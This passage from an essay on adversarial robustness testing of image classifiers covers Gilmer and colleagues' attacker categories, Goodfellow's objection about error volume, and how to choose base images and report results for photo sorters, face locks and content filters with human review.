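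How much this matters is disputed, even within *Motivating the Rules of the Game*. The main text argues that a classifier with errors over a larger volume of the available images should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He thinks that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. His example is the one-step attack, which reaches a set of images with zero volume but still fools most undefended networks.

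Goodfellow's objection seems right. Nearly all of image space is static that nobody will ever submit, so the size of that region alone doesn't make errors there dangerous. The danger depends on whether someone has a reason and a way to submit such an image.

### What attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five categories by what they are allowed to submit. The last column of the table adds the base images that fit each category.

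| Category | What the attacker may submit | Example | Suitable base image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes nobody can detect | They found no convincing one | That image, with a tiny budget |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed visibly but still showing the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector | That image, with large changes |
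| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Getting past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise | Any plausible photograph |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Email spam, or banned pictures on social media | Any image with that content |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone | Noise, a blank, a pattern or a photograph |

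Most of the defence papers they surveyed used rules closest to the first category, where the attacker starts from a randomly chosen photograph and can change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to undetectable changes and did not find one. Less visible changes can help an attacker avoid discovery, but an attacker who fails with a faint change can usually try a larger one or start from a different image. Serban, Poll and Visser go further in *Adversarial Examples – A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon*, arguing that small and large perturbations have the same effect on security because a machine cannot tell them apart.

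That is reasonable when only a machine sees the image. When people see it too, an attack on the machine may achieve little. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. If the wrong person gets the ticket and contests it, somebody will look at the photograph and read the plate correctly. The driver would do better to use a spray or mud that hides the number from people as well.

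A stolen phone with a face lock is the clearest case for noise. The thief doesn't need to preserve a picture or convince a guard, so an abstract pattern is as good as a face if it opens the phone. But some phones measure depth as well as brightness, so the thief has to put a physical object in front of the sensor, and a flat print of static would probably fail. The thief could also use a mask or a photograph of the owner. An attacker without constraints is therefore a reason to include noise in a test, but not to use only noise.

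### Choosing a base image

The following method is a synthesis of these arguments, not a procedure from any one study. It starts with three questions about the system.

1. **Who controls the input?** If nobody has a reason to attack, the best base images are unaltered ones like those the system will receive. An attacker who has to use a particular picture calls for that picture as the base. If the attacker can submit anything, the test needs noise, blanks, patterns and photographs.
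2. **Who else sees the input?** If nobody does, there is no reason to limit how strange an image looks or how far it moves from its base. If a person checks it, the most important base images are ones that the person would find plausible.
3. **May the system answer "none"?** If so, noise and photographs of untrained classes have a correct answer, and the tester can report a false-positive rate. If not, every answer to them is wrong, and the tester can report only how confident the system was.

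For a program that sorts the photographs on someone's phone into albums, the best test is a random sample of photographs from many people's phones, including plenty that belong in no album. The test should also include a few black frames, scored separately like Bitterwolf's unit tests. Noise images made by searching for false positives add little, because the owner supplies the pictures and sees the results, and nobody gains much by fooling the program.

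The developer should disclose where the photographs came from and how somebody checked that the outside ones contained no trained class. If the program can leave a picture unsorted, the developer should report, for the same threshold, the share of outside pictures that the program put in an album and the share of ordinary pictures that it left unsorted. If the program has to choose an album, the developer should disclose that and report the confidence of its wrong answers.

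An unattended face lock differs on the first two questions, because a thief controls the input and nobody is watching. The lock can always refuse, so "not the owner" is the right answer to noise, blanks, patterns, strangers' faces and pictures of the owner. Evaluations should report the results for each kind of input separately, because a thief will choose whichever works best. If static opens the lock 0% of the time, strangers' photographs 0.1% and masks 20%, the relevant figure is 20%, not the average of 6.7%.

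A test of plain static also has to be large, because even if none of 3,000 random squares opens the lock, the true rate could still plausibly be one in 1,000. Such a test also covers only static that nobody has optimised. The developer should therefore disclose how many attempts each attack made, whether the attacker could see the network's scores or gradients, and whether the images reached the lock through its sensor or went straight into the software. The developer should also report how often the lock rejects its owner, since a lock that never opens would pass all these tests.

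A content filter with human review faces two kinds of attacker. The first wants to post a banned picture and needs the filter to call it safe. Gilmer and colleagues note that this attacker can start from any banned image and make obvious changes, as long as they preserve the content. A test that allows only small changes to a fixed set of pictures would therefore make the filter look stronger than it is.

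The second attacker wants the filter to flag harmless pictures, either to get someone into trouble or to overload the reviewers. Framing someone requires an ordinary photograph that the victim would keep or share, as with forged hash collisions, but static may be enough to overload reviewers. If a reviewer needs 2 seconds to dismiss static and 20 seconds to check a photograph, 1,000 false alarms take about half an hour to review with static and five and a half hours with photographs, so a test on static alone would miss most of the reviewing time an attacker could cause.

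For both attackers, the developer should report the error rates before and after human review, the size of the changes allowed, the time reviewers spent on each kind of image, and whether they knew a test was under way. Reviewers who expect altered images are likely to look more carefully than usual.
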